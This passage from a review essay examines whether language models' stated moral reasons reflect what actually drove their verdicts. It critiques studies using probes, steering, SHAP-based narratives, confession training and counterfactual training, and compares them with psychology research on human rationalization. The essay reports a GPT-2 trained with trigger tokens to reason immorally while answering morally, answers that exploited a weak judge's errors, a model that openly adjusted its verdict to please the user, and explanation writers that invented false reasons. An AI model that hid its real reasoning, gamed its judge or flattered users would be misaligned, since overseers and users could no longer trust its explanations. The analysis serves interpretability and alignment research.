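Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, studied models that do write out their reasons. They ran preliminary experiments on six OpenAI models. For the main analysis, GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each answered 1,200 questions from three existing sets. Before answering, the models wrote out their reasoning in four steps: naming the moral issue, considering intentions and context, evaluating from multiple perspectives, and reaching a judgment.

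Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points for each step among five ethical theories: Kantian duty, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two forms of social contract theory. The theory with the most points changed in 55 to 58% of moves from one step to the next. Only 16 to 18% of the chains of thought kept the same leading theory throughout.

A change in which theory leads may mean very little, since the leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points. Huang and colleagues interpret the wide spread of points as a sign of genuine engagement with several theories, but a labeller that couldn't decide between the theories would produce the same spread.

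Their check against human annotators doesn't rule this out. The average cosine similarity was 0.859, where 1 means that two divisions have identical proportions, but divisions this even all score as similar on that measure. For example, someone who gave every theory 20 points without thinking would score 0.89 against a division of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5.

Huang and colleagues next trained linear probes on the two open models to predict the division of points from the hidden state at the end of each step. They measured error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Suppose the labeller gave the five theories 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 points. Predicting 20 for every theory would give a divergence of 0.33, while predicting 30, 30, 20, 15 and 5 would give 0.07.

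| Model | Baseline | Best probe | Reduction | Layer of the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.159 | 0.123 | 22.2% | 63 of 81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.165 | 0.137 | 16.8% | 17 of 81 |

The baseline uses only the typical division for each of the four steps, so the hidden states added information. Most of the error remained, though, and many layers did almost as well as the best one.

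It is less clear what the probes detected. The labels describe the text of a step, and the hidden state comes from the end of that same text, so a probe could succeed just because the hidden state encodes what the model has written. To check this, one could run a different model on the same text and train a probe on its hidden states. If that probe did equally well, the original result would be no evidence of how the first model came to write those reasons, let alone how it reached its verdict.

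Steering might have helped, but the results are inconclusive. Huang and colleagues computed the direction from chains of thought that changed theory to ones that kept to a single theory, and added it to the models' internal activity as they wrote. Before steering, the consistent chains led to correct answers slightly more often. With steering, this lead rose from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen and fell from 1.3 to -0.2 in Llama. With about 200 consistent and 300 inconsistent chains per model, each of these gaps has a standard error of more than 4 points, so chance could easily explain both changes. Also, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, only the steered models ran in a compressed form.

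They also propose a score called Moral Representation Consistency. Despite its name, it uses only the labels given to the text, not the hidden states. The score is the average of three numbers: the share of steps led by the most common theory, the share of moves between steps where the leading theory stays the same, and one minus a measure of how evenly the points are spread. If the leading theories are duty, duty, utilitarianism and duty, and the spread is typical of the study, the score is about (0.75 + 0.33 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.38. If duty leads all four steps with the same spread, the score is about 0.69.

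The score correlates almost perfectly (r = 0.961) with GPT-OSS-120B's ratings of coherence. Huang and colleagues rightly decline to call this validation, because they instructed the model to give high marks for keeping one theory and low marks for switching. Human annotators, who saw no such labels, rated consistent and inconsistent chains almost identically, between 81.2 and 81.3 out of 100.

Even a perfect measure of coherence would not measure faithfulness. Suppose the order of the options decides the verdict on Dana, and the model writes four steps about the duty to keep promises. Those steps would score very well on coherence, and better than an accurate report from a model that weighed the promise against the pleasure of the brother's visit. Sticking to one theory also isn't clearly desirable. In one of the preliminary experiments, models that reasoned in steps were right 60.8% of the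 time when they could use any theory and 53.4% when they had to use only one.

### An audit of labelled neurons

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded the activity of one small model on 54 prompts without interfering with it. The prompts included 31 versions of the trolley problem, along with other dilemmas, policy questions and role-play. The researchers used a platform from Transluce that automatically describes each neuron. They counted a neuron as ethical if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm" or "fairness", except for 88 neurons that they excluded by hand.

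About 5% of the neurons that the platform listed for a prompt were ethical by this definition, and this share varied little between types of prompt. It's hard to know whether that is a lot without non-moral prompts for comparison. Ethical neurons ranked higher on the trolley problems, where the most active one typically came third among the listed neurons, compared with ninth for the role-play and for the mixed set of dilemmas and policy questions. A single neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people, accounts for much of this difference. If it isn't counted as ethical, the typical rank on the trolley problems drops to sixth or seventh.

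The internal activity prominently reflected words from each scenario's setting. When the platform grouped neurons by topic, the largest group for the standard trolley problem concerned rail transport. A version with a military order produced a military group, and versions about sports fans produced a sports group.

Dasdan and colleagues decline to conclude that the model thinks about trains and hardly at all about ethics. Medical or legal knowledge can be part of a good judgment about a medical or legal dilemma, and a neuron can carry morally relevant information without having a moral description. They also don't treat a high rank as evidence of influence, or claim that the setting's vocabulary swayed any verdict. They call that last possibility the "vocabulary trap" and leave it to future experiments.

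Their caution is justified, and anyone studying faithfulness has a further reason for it. The platform pools activity from the prompt and the model's reply, so an ethical neuron may have been active because the model was writing a moral justification rather than deciding. The recorded activity and verdicts also come from separate runs.

Dasdan and colleagues contrast their audit with studies that intervene, including one by Lee and colleagues on moral self-correction, in which a model revises an answer without outside feedback. Lee and colleagues found that asking six models to self-correct shifted their internal activity along directions similar to those researchers use for steering. On this account, a verbal instruction has partly the same effect as changing the model's internal activity directly.

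### Reasoning without words

Some experimental models don't write a chain of thought, so there is no reasoning text to check. Instead, they feed their hidden state back in as the next input several times before answering. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a model of this type to reason immorally while answering morally, then tried to detect the immoral reasoning with probes.

Ramjee trained GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, on MoralChain, a dataset of 12,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. Ramjee added two artificial trigger tokens. T accompanied immoral reasoning, and O allowed that reasoning to affect the answer. During training, hidden states gradually replaced the written reasoning.

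| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in the training examples | Moral answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| T | Immoral | 91.7% |
| O | Moral | 93.8% |
| T and O | Immoral | 12.4% |

Ramjee trained probes to tell prompts with both triggers from prompts with only O. He then tested them on prompts with only T and prompts with no trigger, where the answers look nearly the same. The probes were right 89.4% of the time at the first of six hidden reasoning steps, but this fell to 58.3% by the sixth, not far above guessing. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning something immoral early on and suppressing it later.

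A probe that had learned only to detect T would also pass, because T is present on one side of both comparisons and absent from the other. Its accuracy might well fade over the six steps too, as the trace of the trigger grew weaker. Ramjee could check for this by training a second token to go with immoral reasoning and testing whether probes trained on T also detect it. The study did not include interventions, but another option would be to remove the direction that the probe uses and see whether the model still gives immoral answers when both triggers are present.

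### An experiment that could settle a case

A researcher could combine these methods to directly test the explanation that Dana was wrong because her friend had planned around her promise. The researcher would first find features that represent someone relying on a promise. This seems feasible, since Yu and colleagues found features in one Llama model that separate physical suffering from emotional distress. Following Liga and colleagues, the researcher would compare cases that differ only in whether the friend relied on Dana, keep the rest of the wording identical, and check the features on new cases.

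The researcher would then suppress those features while the model reaches its verdict, and measure how often it answers "wrong" and how often its explanation cites the friend's plans. Suppressing an equal number of unrelated features would show how much of any change comes from suppressing features in general.

As in the tea case, the fair comparison is between explanations of the same verdict, since even a rationalization would change if the verdict did. Suppose suppression reduces "wrong" from 70% of runs to 40%. The researcher would check whether the explanations in that 40% cite the friend's plans less often than explanations of "wrong" did before suppression.

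The suppression also has to end before the model begins its explanation. Otherwise the model might leave out the friend's plans only because it could no longer represent them.

| "Wrong" after suppression | Explanations of "wrong" | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Less common | Cite the plans less | The plans affected the verdict, and the explanation tracks this |
| Less common | Cite the plans as often | The plans affected the verdict, but the model cites them whether or not they did |
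| As common | Cite the plans as often | The stated reason is a rationalization |
| As common | Cite the plans less | The features affect what the model writes but not what it decides |

A verdict that stays the same after the suppression is the hardest result to interpret. Other parts of the model may carry the same information, as in the model that Goel and colleagues studied, and the researcher may have missed some of the features. Deleting the friend's plans from the prompt would help, because if that changes the verdict and the suppression doesn't, the search for features was incomplete.

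The intervention studies by Yu and colleagues and by Liga and colleagues measured ratings and verdicts but did not collect explanations. Huang and colleagues came closer by steering models that wrote reasons before answering, but they steered towards consistency in general, not towards or away from a particular reason. Dasdan and colleagues propose a test in which researchers would reword a dilemma without changing its moral content, record any change in the verdict or the substantive reasons, and then intervene on the features that the wording activates to see whether those features caused the change.

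## Ways to make moral explanations more faithful

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the writing of the explanation. Some researchers do this by first measuring what caused a decision, then using a language model only to write the explanation. Others train models to report what drives their choices, or reward explanations that help an observer predict the model's verdicts on altered cases. Few of these experiments involve moral verdicts, and most of the evidence comes from tasks involving loans, exams, condos and logic questions.

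### Writing the story from measured causes

The measurement usually consists of Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Researchers now use them to divide a prediction among the features of a case. Suppose a researcher sends a model four versions of Dana's case and measures the probability of "wrong" in each:

| | Friend didn't rely on Dana | Friend relied on Dana |
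|---|---|---|
| Dana made no promise | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Dana made a promise | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If we start with neither fact and add them one at a time, the promise adds 0.3 when it comes first (0.5 − 0.2) and 0.6 when it comes after the friend's reliance (0.9 − 0.3). Its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The friend's reliance adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.7, the difference between the version with both facts and the version with neither.

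Shapley values also handle the case of the written promise and the petrol money, where removing one fact at a time shows no effect. Suppose either fact alone raises "wrong" from 0.2 to 0.9, and both together raise it no further. Each fact then adds 0.7 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so each gets the average, 0.35. But the number of versions to test doubles with every added feature, so ten features require 1,024.

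He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, turned such measurements into stories. They worked with 100 predictions by conventional software about matters such as loans, strokes and school exams. For each prediction:

1. SHAP, a standard tool for computing Shapley values, produces a ranked table of features
2. a language model tells a story about the four most important ones
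3. a second copy of the model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the story
4. a simple program compares these with the table and lists any errors
5. the first copy revises the story, up to twice.

He and Martens started with 100 stories by an older DeepSeek model, deliberately choosing the worst of four batches. The checker flagged errors in 30 of them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as writer and checker, that number fell to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. The final count could be too low, because the same checker guided the revisions and He and Martens did not inspect the stories that passed. They do cite an earlier validation, with a different model, in which the checker missed no errors. A story can also pass by being vague, since "many absences" counts as a correct value.

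Another version added a critic that suggested ways to make the story flow better. After two revisions, 28 stories still had errors, and the accuracy of the rankings had fallen from 0.905 to 0.860. The comparison with the version without a critic isn't quite fair, because that version left correct stories alone, while this one kept revising them. But the most common cause of the remaining errors was the critic's advice, such as grouping similar features or reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense.

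Writers can make the same mistake without a critic. In one exam prediction, a lack of family support had raised the student's estimated chance of passing, but the writer said it had lowered that chance.

### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, show who may be affected by such errors. They had five models explain why 400 people received unfavourable decisions, such as a refused loan or promotion. Each model received the three most important features with their SHAP values, and nobody corrected the stories.

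| Model | Direction of influence correct | Rank correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the direction errors, the story presented a feature that counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In the promotion cases, one to five years of work experience counted in favour of everyone who had it, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 stories. A larger share of women than men had that much experience (53% against 26%), so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Withholding people's sex and age from the model doesn't remove such errors, because they depend on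 the facts of the case.

Some stories seem to go wrong because a story about a bad outcome needs a bad cause. In a third of the student cases, all three top features favoured passing, yet the decision was to assign remedial classes. Two of the models then generated stories that presented strengths as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". A faithful story could have explained that the rule assigned remedial classes at a predicted failure risk of just 10%, so a student with a good record could easily be included. Moral stories usually have a wrongdoer, so they could go wrong in the same way whenever the real reason for a verdict is only a threshold or something similar.

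A separate reviewer can catch some of these errors. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft for a patient that listed hypertension among the reasons the software had predicted a stroke, when hypertension had in fact lowered the estimate. The reviewing model sent the draft back. The reviewer also checks that a story describes the software's behaviour and doesn't claim to give the causes of a disease. Stories about Dana need the same check, because they easily shift from explaining why the model answered "wrong" to explaining why the friend was upset.

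### What the measurements leave out

A story that passes every check is only shown to match the table. He and Martens assume that the SHAP values describe the software correctly, and they check only the rank, direction and value of each feature. One of their stories explains that a footballer was unlikely to be named man of the match because his team hadn't scored, "since goals are typically decisive in earning individual accolades". The table supports the first part, but the writer made up the reason after "since". Most of the text in a moral justification consists of reasons of this kind.

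A moral case told in prose, like Dana's, also has no ready list of features, whereas a loan application arrives as columns of data. Researchers can treat each word as a feature, but Sun points out that scores for single words don't show when words matter together. In Sun's fact-checking example, a name matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence. "Promised" and "cancelled" are similar, since neither describes much of an offence without the other.

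The researcher could instead list the facts of the case, as Matton and colleagues did, and add the order of the options and the narrative point of view. The results then depend on how finely the list divides the facts. In the petrol example, the written promise had a Shapley value of 0.35. If the researcher lists taking the money and keeping it as separate facts, and each would be enough for a verdict of "wrong", the promise's value drops to 0.23, although the model hasn't changed.

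### Training models to report their own weights

Nobody knows how much weight a model gives to a promise, so it is hard to tell whether the model reports that weight correctly. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Self-Interpretability* by training models to use weights the researchers had picked at random.

They invented 100 choosers with names such as Macbeth and Thor. Macbeth always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight w between −100 and 100, and Macbeth picked the condo with the higher score:

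score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

where each a is the condo's value on one attribute, adjusted to a common scale. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in versions from 2024, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never mentioned the weights. From the models' later choices, the researchers estimated the weights that each model had actually learned, which were close to the intended ones (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87).

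Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models, in separate conversations, to choose as Macbeth but report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute, so the models couldn't infer the weights by looking back at their choices. In a second round of training, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
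|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, which had not learned the weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters with no trained weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters with no trained weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

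The results for trained weights are good evidence that a model can report something true about its choices that it couldn't have guessed, but they don't show that it does so by introspection. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training the models to choose as Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's preferences.

The results for new characters are harder to interpret because the models relied on what they already believed about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. General knowledge could therefore produce both the choices and accurate reports about them. The same problem would affect moral weights, since a model could score quite well by repeating what most people consider important.

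A moral version of the condo experiment could use 100 invented judges who give random weights to promises, harm, consent and loyalty. Some should have weights that nobody would defend, such as counting a poor person's life for less, to test whether models still report accurately when the truth sounds bad. The condo experiment can't test this because no report about ceiling heights would sound bad.

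### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubtful judgment calls. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

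In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but got the counts wrong, then wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, so it doesn't show what fraction of violations went unconfessed. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

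OpenAI also used a weak model to judge both answers and confessions. The answers increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes, but the confessions became more accurate. OpenAI thinks this happens because it is generally easier to give a true account with evidence than to invent one that convinces the judge. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), four OpenAI researchers compare confessions to an "anonymous tip line", because the model is rewarded for reporting its own misbehaviour and also keeps the reward it earned by misbehaving. They present the effect of confessions on honesty as a hypothesis.

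The argument about evidence works for word counts, because a judge can count the words, but it works badly for Dana's case, because the conversation doesn't show whether the order of the options decided the verdict. A false story about trust is as easy to write as a true one, and a judge can't tell them apart. Confessions are also meant to report broken instructions, and nobody instructed the model to ignore the order of the options. Even if someone had, the model might not have confessed, since OpenAI reports that nearly all missed confessions came from confusion or from violations the model hadn't noticed. A judge would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as the verdict when the options are swapped.

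### Testing a reason on altered cases

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes a test that provides evidence of whether a model's explanation is faithful. An observer tries to predict the model's answer to an altered question, once with the explanation and once without it. If the explanation is faithful, it should improve the predictions.

Suppose Priya posts an embarrassing photo of a colleague on the company website without asking her, and the company's rules forbid posting such photos. A model answers "wrong" and explains that the colleague hadn't consented. If this is the reason, the verdict should change when the colleague agrees beforehand. If the model still answers "wrong" just as often, the lack of consent either didn't matter or was one of several facts that were each enough to produce the verdict.

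A change to "not wrong" isn't conclusive either. A model that objected only to the embarrassment might also excuse Priya if the colleague had agreed to it. The researcher therefore needs cases that separate the possible reasons, and can use them to choose between explanations:

| Change to the case | Model's verdict | Prediction from "no consent" | Prediction from "embarrassing" | Prediction from "against the rules" |
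|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague agreed beforehand | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The photo is flattering | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| The rules allow such photos | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Correct predictions | | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The researcher would keep the explanation about consent. If the model treats embarrassment as excusable when the colleague agrees, one prediction in the fourth column would become correct, but the flattering photo would still support the consent explanation. However, no row swaps the answer options, so an explanation that mentioned their order would do no better on this test, even if it were true.

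The comparison with observers who haven't seen the explanation is especially important in moral cases, because most observers would expect consent to matter and could predict the first row without the explanation.

### Training on altered cases

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that helps a second model, the simulator, predict their answers. The simulator reads a question with the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts how the first model would answer an altered version of the question. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator gets it right or ten attempts have failed. Training then makes the first model more likely to produce reasoning that led to correct predictions and less likely to produce reasoning that misled the simulator.

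The main tests used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with logic and law questions and two sets of moral questions from ETHICS. In one experiment, the original question contained a planted cue that was missing from the altered version. The score combined how often the simulator detected a cue's influence with how often it avoided false alarms, and it rose by 31 to 48 points on all four sets. On the logic questions, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

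In one of the moral questions, a woman asked whether it was unacceptable that she had eaten a donut her husband was saving for the morning. The prompt added that the user thought the answer was no. Before training, the model reasoned that eating the donut was minor and perhaps rude, and answered no. After training, it reasoned that she had disregarded her husband's wishes and that the answer would normally be yes, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and answered no.

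From the new text, the woman can see how little weight to give the "no". But the model writes this text before its answer, so the text could itself have caused the "no", not just revealed an existing influence. The reasoning would still be faithful, but partly because training had changed how the model reached its verdict.

The other experiment used altered questions written by a model, which is closer to the example about consent. Hase and Potts kept only questions where the simulator's answer differed from the first model's, so that the simulator couldn't predict the first model's answer by common sense alone. The gains were much smaller. On moral questions about justice, the benefit of reading the reasoning rose from 1.5 to 3 percentage points. On everyday moral questions, the predictions improved only because the first model's answers had become easier to predict.

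In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward the model more directly. They insert a word into the text and give a reward of 1 if the explanation mentions a word that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. In their illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model says Jordan did this to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is added, the model says Jordan did it to take credit, so its explanation should mention "secretly".

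They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. After training on inserted words, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it rose from near zero to 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. The paper's text gives the same figures for opinions after a different kind of training, in which models only predict whether an insertion changed their answer, so one pair may be a copying error.

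Before training, Cheah and colleagues also labelled which insertions were influential, and they never updated the labels. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the models' decisions shifting towards those labels. Their automatic check for mentions only looks for forms of the inserted word, so it would count "the word 'secretly' made no difference" as acknowledging the insertion.

### What the reward teaches

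Rewarding explanations for how good they sound doesn't reward faithfulness, because the rating depends on the text and not on what caused the verdict. Suppose raters give the story about Dana's betrayal of trust 9 out of 10, and "The case was close, and you listed 'wrong' first" 2 out of 10. They would give the same ratings whether trust or the order of the options decided the verdict. Training on these ratings makes the story about trust more common in both situations. The story then replaces the true explanation when the order decided the verdict. He and Martens' critic had a similar effect without training, because its suggestions for better prose introduced new errors.

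Rewarding a model for passing a faithfulness test avoids this problem but creates another. The model may learn to report whatever influences its answers, or it may learn a narrower habit, such as mentioning any opinion in the prompt that matches its answer. Both would earn a high reward, so researchers can tell them apart only by testing the model on influences absent from its training.

So far, these tests suggest that much of the learning is narrow. Hase and Potts' method carried over to new cues in favour of an answer, raising a large Qwen model's score from 34% to 72%. For cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. They also found no transfer between planted cues and the model-written questions. In Cheah and colleagues' study, training Llama on inserted words carried over slightly to opinions (a correlation of 0.18), but training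 it on opinions did not carry over to inserted words. Qwen showed no such transfer.

Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train the reasoning text itself in the most advanced models, because this could encourage deception. They suggest training models to describe their choices separately instead, in the hope that this also makes their reasoning more faithful.

A model that learns to reveal only the kinds of influence covered in training can also mislead readers more than one that learns nothing. Suppose cues change 30% of verdicts, detection rates match those Hase and Potts report for the logic questions, and the false-alarm rate is 3%. Before training, about 28% of the explanations that don't reveal a cue's influence would conceal one. After training, only about 5% would, so readers could reasonably start to trust such explanations. But the figure may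 still be 28% for an influence that the training didn't cover. If the order of the options is such an influence, Dana would become more confident in the story about trust without having any better reason to believe it.

Developers could keep some influences, such as option order and point of view, out of training and use them only for testing. This protection weakens if they repeatedly choose the version of a model that does best on those tests, because they are then selecting partly for test performance.

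## Why it matters whether the stated reasons were the real ones

Dana could object that people are no better. Her friends also give reasons for their moral opinions, and nobody checks those reasons by swapping the order of the options. But psychologists have run similar checks on people, and the results partly support her.

### How people explain their own judgments

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the one on the far left, and they explained their choices by qualities such as the knit or the workmanship. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had any effect when the researchers asked about it.

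Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their behaviour usually infer its causes from common beliefs about what causes such behaviour, rather than observing them. In one experiment, students read a job applicant's file in versions that differed in details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during an interview. The students' reports of how these details had influenced them were close to the guesses of people who hadn't read the file, and mostly far from the measured effects. The exception was their judgment of the applicant's intelligence, where the common beliefs happened to be right.

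In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) point out that the shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right and favoured the last pair. A shopper who did this could truthfully deny that position had influenced her, although position determined which pair came last. She may even have seen a finer knit in that pair. Similarly, a planted cue can change a model's reasoning, which then changes its answer.

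Jonathan Haidt (2001) applied the idea to morality in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. He argued that a moral judgment usually comes from a quick intuition, and that reasoning follows, mainly to persuade other people. His best-known evidence comes from responses to a story about Julie and Mark, an adult sister and brother who have sex once, use two forms of contraception and keep it secret. In a small unpublished study, most students said this was wrong. They cited dangers such as birth defects, and when the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many gave up those reasons but still said it was wrong, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

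Later researchers disagreed about whether these students really lacked reasons. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that many readers don't believe the story's assurances that nobody will be harmed. When the researchers excluded participants who endorsed possible harm as a reason, dumbfounding almost disappeared. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020) replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* that endorsing a reason doesn't show that a judgment rests on it. When they also required participants to state the reason themselves and apply it consistently to other cases, dumbfounding reappeared. Researchers apply essentially the same test to models' stated principles.

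Reasons can also change people's moral verdicts. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton and colleagues gave people either a strong or a weak argument that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong. People who had two minutes to think were more accepting after the strong argument than after the weak one. Among those who answered immediately, the strength of the argument made no clear difference.

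In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements, including one on whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight terrorism. A hidden patch on the clipboard then reversed the meaning of two statements and left the ratings in place. When the researchers asked participants to explain their ratings, 69% accepted at least one of the reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally at least once for the opposite of what they had marked.

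Some of them may have trusted the form over their own memory, or not wanted to tell a stranger that it was wrong. People may also know more about their choices than they say when quickly asked why. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with photographs of faces. Participants normally noticed about a third of the swaps, but they noticed 80% when an interviewer first helped them recall how they had chosen.

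A researcher could easily play the same trick on a model by changing "wrong" to "not wrong" in the record of the conversation and asking it to explain the verdict. If the model did so fluently, that would show it can defend a verdict it never gave but, as with the people in the park, not that its ordinary explanations are false.

### Can a false reason be useful?

Fiery Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* that making up reasons for an action afterward can be useful. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct and social norms, which may contain useful information that nobody has put into words. Someone who has acted on a habit can ask what beliefs and desires would have made the act sensible, and then adopt them. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction, because it is false about the past but can improve later reasoning.

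Suppose Dana always feels uneasy about cancelling on a particular friend and decides it must be because the friend only asks for help when she really needs it. Dana may never have had that thought before, but if it is true, it can help her decide what to do next time.

This defence only partly carries over to language models. It requires that whatever produced the verdict contain something worth extracting. A tendency learned from millions of human judgments might, but a preference for whichever option is listed first does not. The reason also has to affect later decisions. Explaining a verdict doesn't normally change a model's parameters, so the reason can affect later verdicts only while the explanation remains in the prompt, unless a developer trains a model on it.

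### The case for judging the reasons alone

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people affected by an automated decision need a good justification for it, not an account of its causes. They rely on the distinction between motivating and normative reasons, which the corrupt Chancellor's sugar tax illustrated.

Babic and colleagues' main analogy is an appeals court. The appeals judge reviews whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound. She doesn't investigate what actually led the trial judge to the decision, which the trial judge may not know either. They also point out that people have trusted paracetamol for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. That trust comes from clinical trials and the institutions that run and check them.

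They conclude that a system can deserve trust without being understood, as long as it is reliable and justifiable. It is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. In their example, an algorithm ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney. All the White patients are in their fifties and in poor health, all the Black patients are in their twenties and in good health, and the White patients occupy the first 50 places. Tom, a Black patient, is 57th. He needs to know whether anything could justify the ranking, and he couldn't learn that from a list of the features that influenced it.

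Babic and colleagues think that people should generally do the justifying themselves rather than rely on stories that models write, because facts about what most people believe can't settle which values should take priority. They add that a narrative is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads. Their standard also applies to patterns of decisions. Someone who treats the sickest patients first and later switches to the poorest may have an acceptable reason for each decision but still owes an explanation for the switch, which a paragraph about one verdict can't provide.

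Another of their examples counts against them. They imagine an algorithm for allocating organs that is transparent and fair, except that it reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust, since people who learned about the red cars would trust the algorithm less. But those people would be right to trust it less, and they would do so only because they had learned what influenced its decisions. If they had been given only a sound argument for their place in the queue, they would have kept trusting it.

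Babic and colleagues could reply that an audit of the outcomes might find the problem, but it would do so only if the auditor thought to compare drivers of red sports cars with everyone else. Suppose these drivers get an organ 45% of the time and other patients 50%. The auditor would need records of about 780 such drivers for an 80% chance of detecting the gap by the usual statistical standard. If one patient in 100 drives a red sports car, that requires records of about 78,000 patients.

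The appeals court does consider some causes of a ruling. As Babic and colleagues note, evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe would matter on appeal. Courts can usually leave a judge's motives aside because they have other protections against bad ones, such as rules that remove judges with a personal interest in a case. Models have no similar protection against being influenced by the order of the options.

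### The case for caring what the verdict responds to

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They regard evidence of competence as crucial for predicting what a model will do and for deciding how far the public should trust it.

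The philosopher Joshua May, one of the co-authors, gave an example to the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's verdict should therefore change when the party is added and stay the same when the day changes. The team proposes tests that vary many relevant and irrelevant details in this way and use cases that can't have been in the model's training data. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he expects that future ones might.

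Competence in this sense is different from faithfulness. A model could respond to the right considerations and then describe them badly, as people do when they make good decisions by instinct. Counterfactual tests can measure competence without any explanation from the model. Tests that covered everything would make faithful explanations unnecessary for predicting a model's verdicts, but tests can only cover details that someone thought to vary. A faithful explanation could reveal an influence that nobody had thought of.

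Snoswell and colleagues want models to be reasonable in the way people expect of one another, which means avoiding clearly unacceptable verdicts, supporting verdicts with adequate reasons, treating similar cases alike and making only understandable mistakes. They think a justification is valuable only to the extent that it states considerations the model would treat as equally binding in similar situations, because that consistency lets people predict the model's conduct and cooperate with it.

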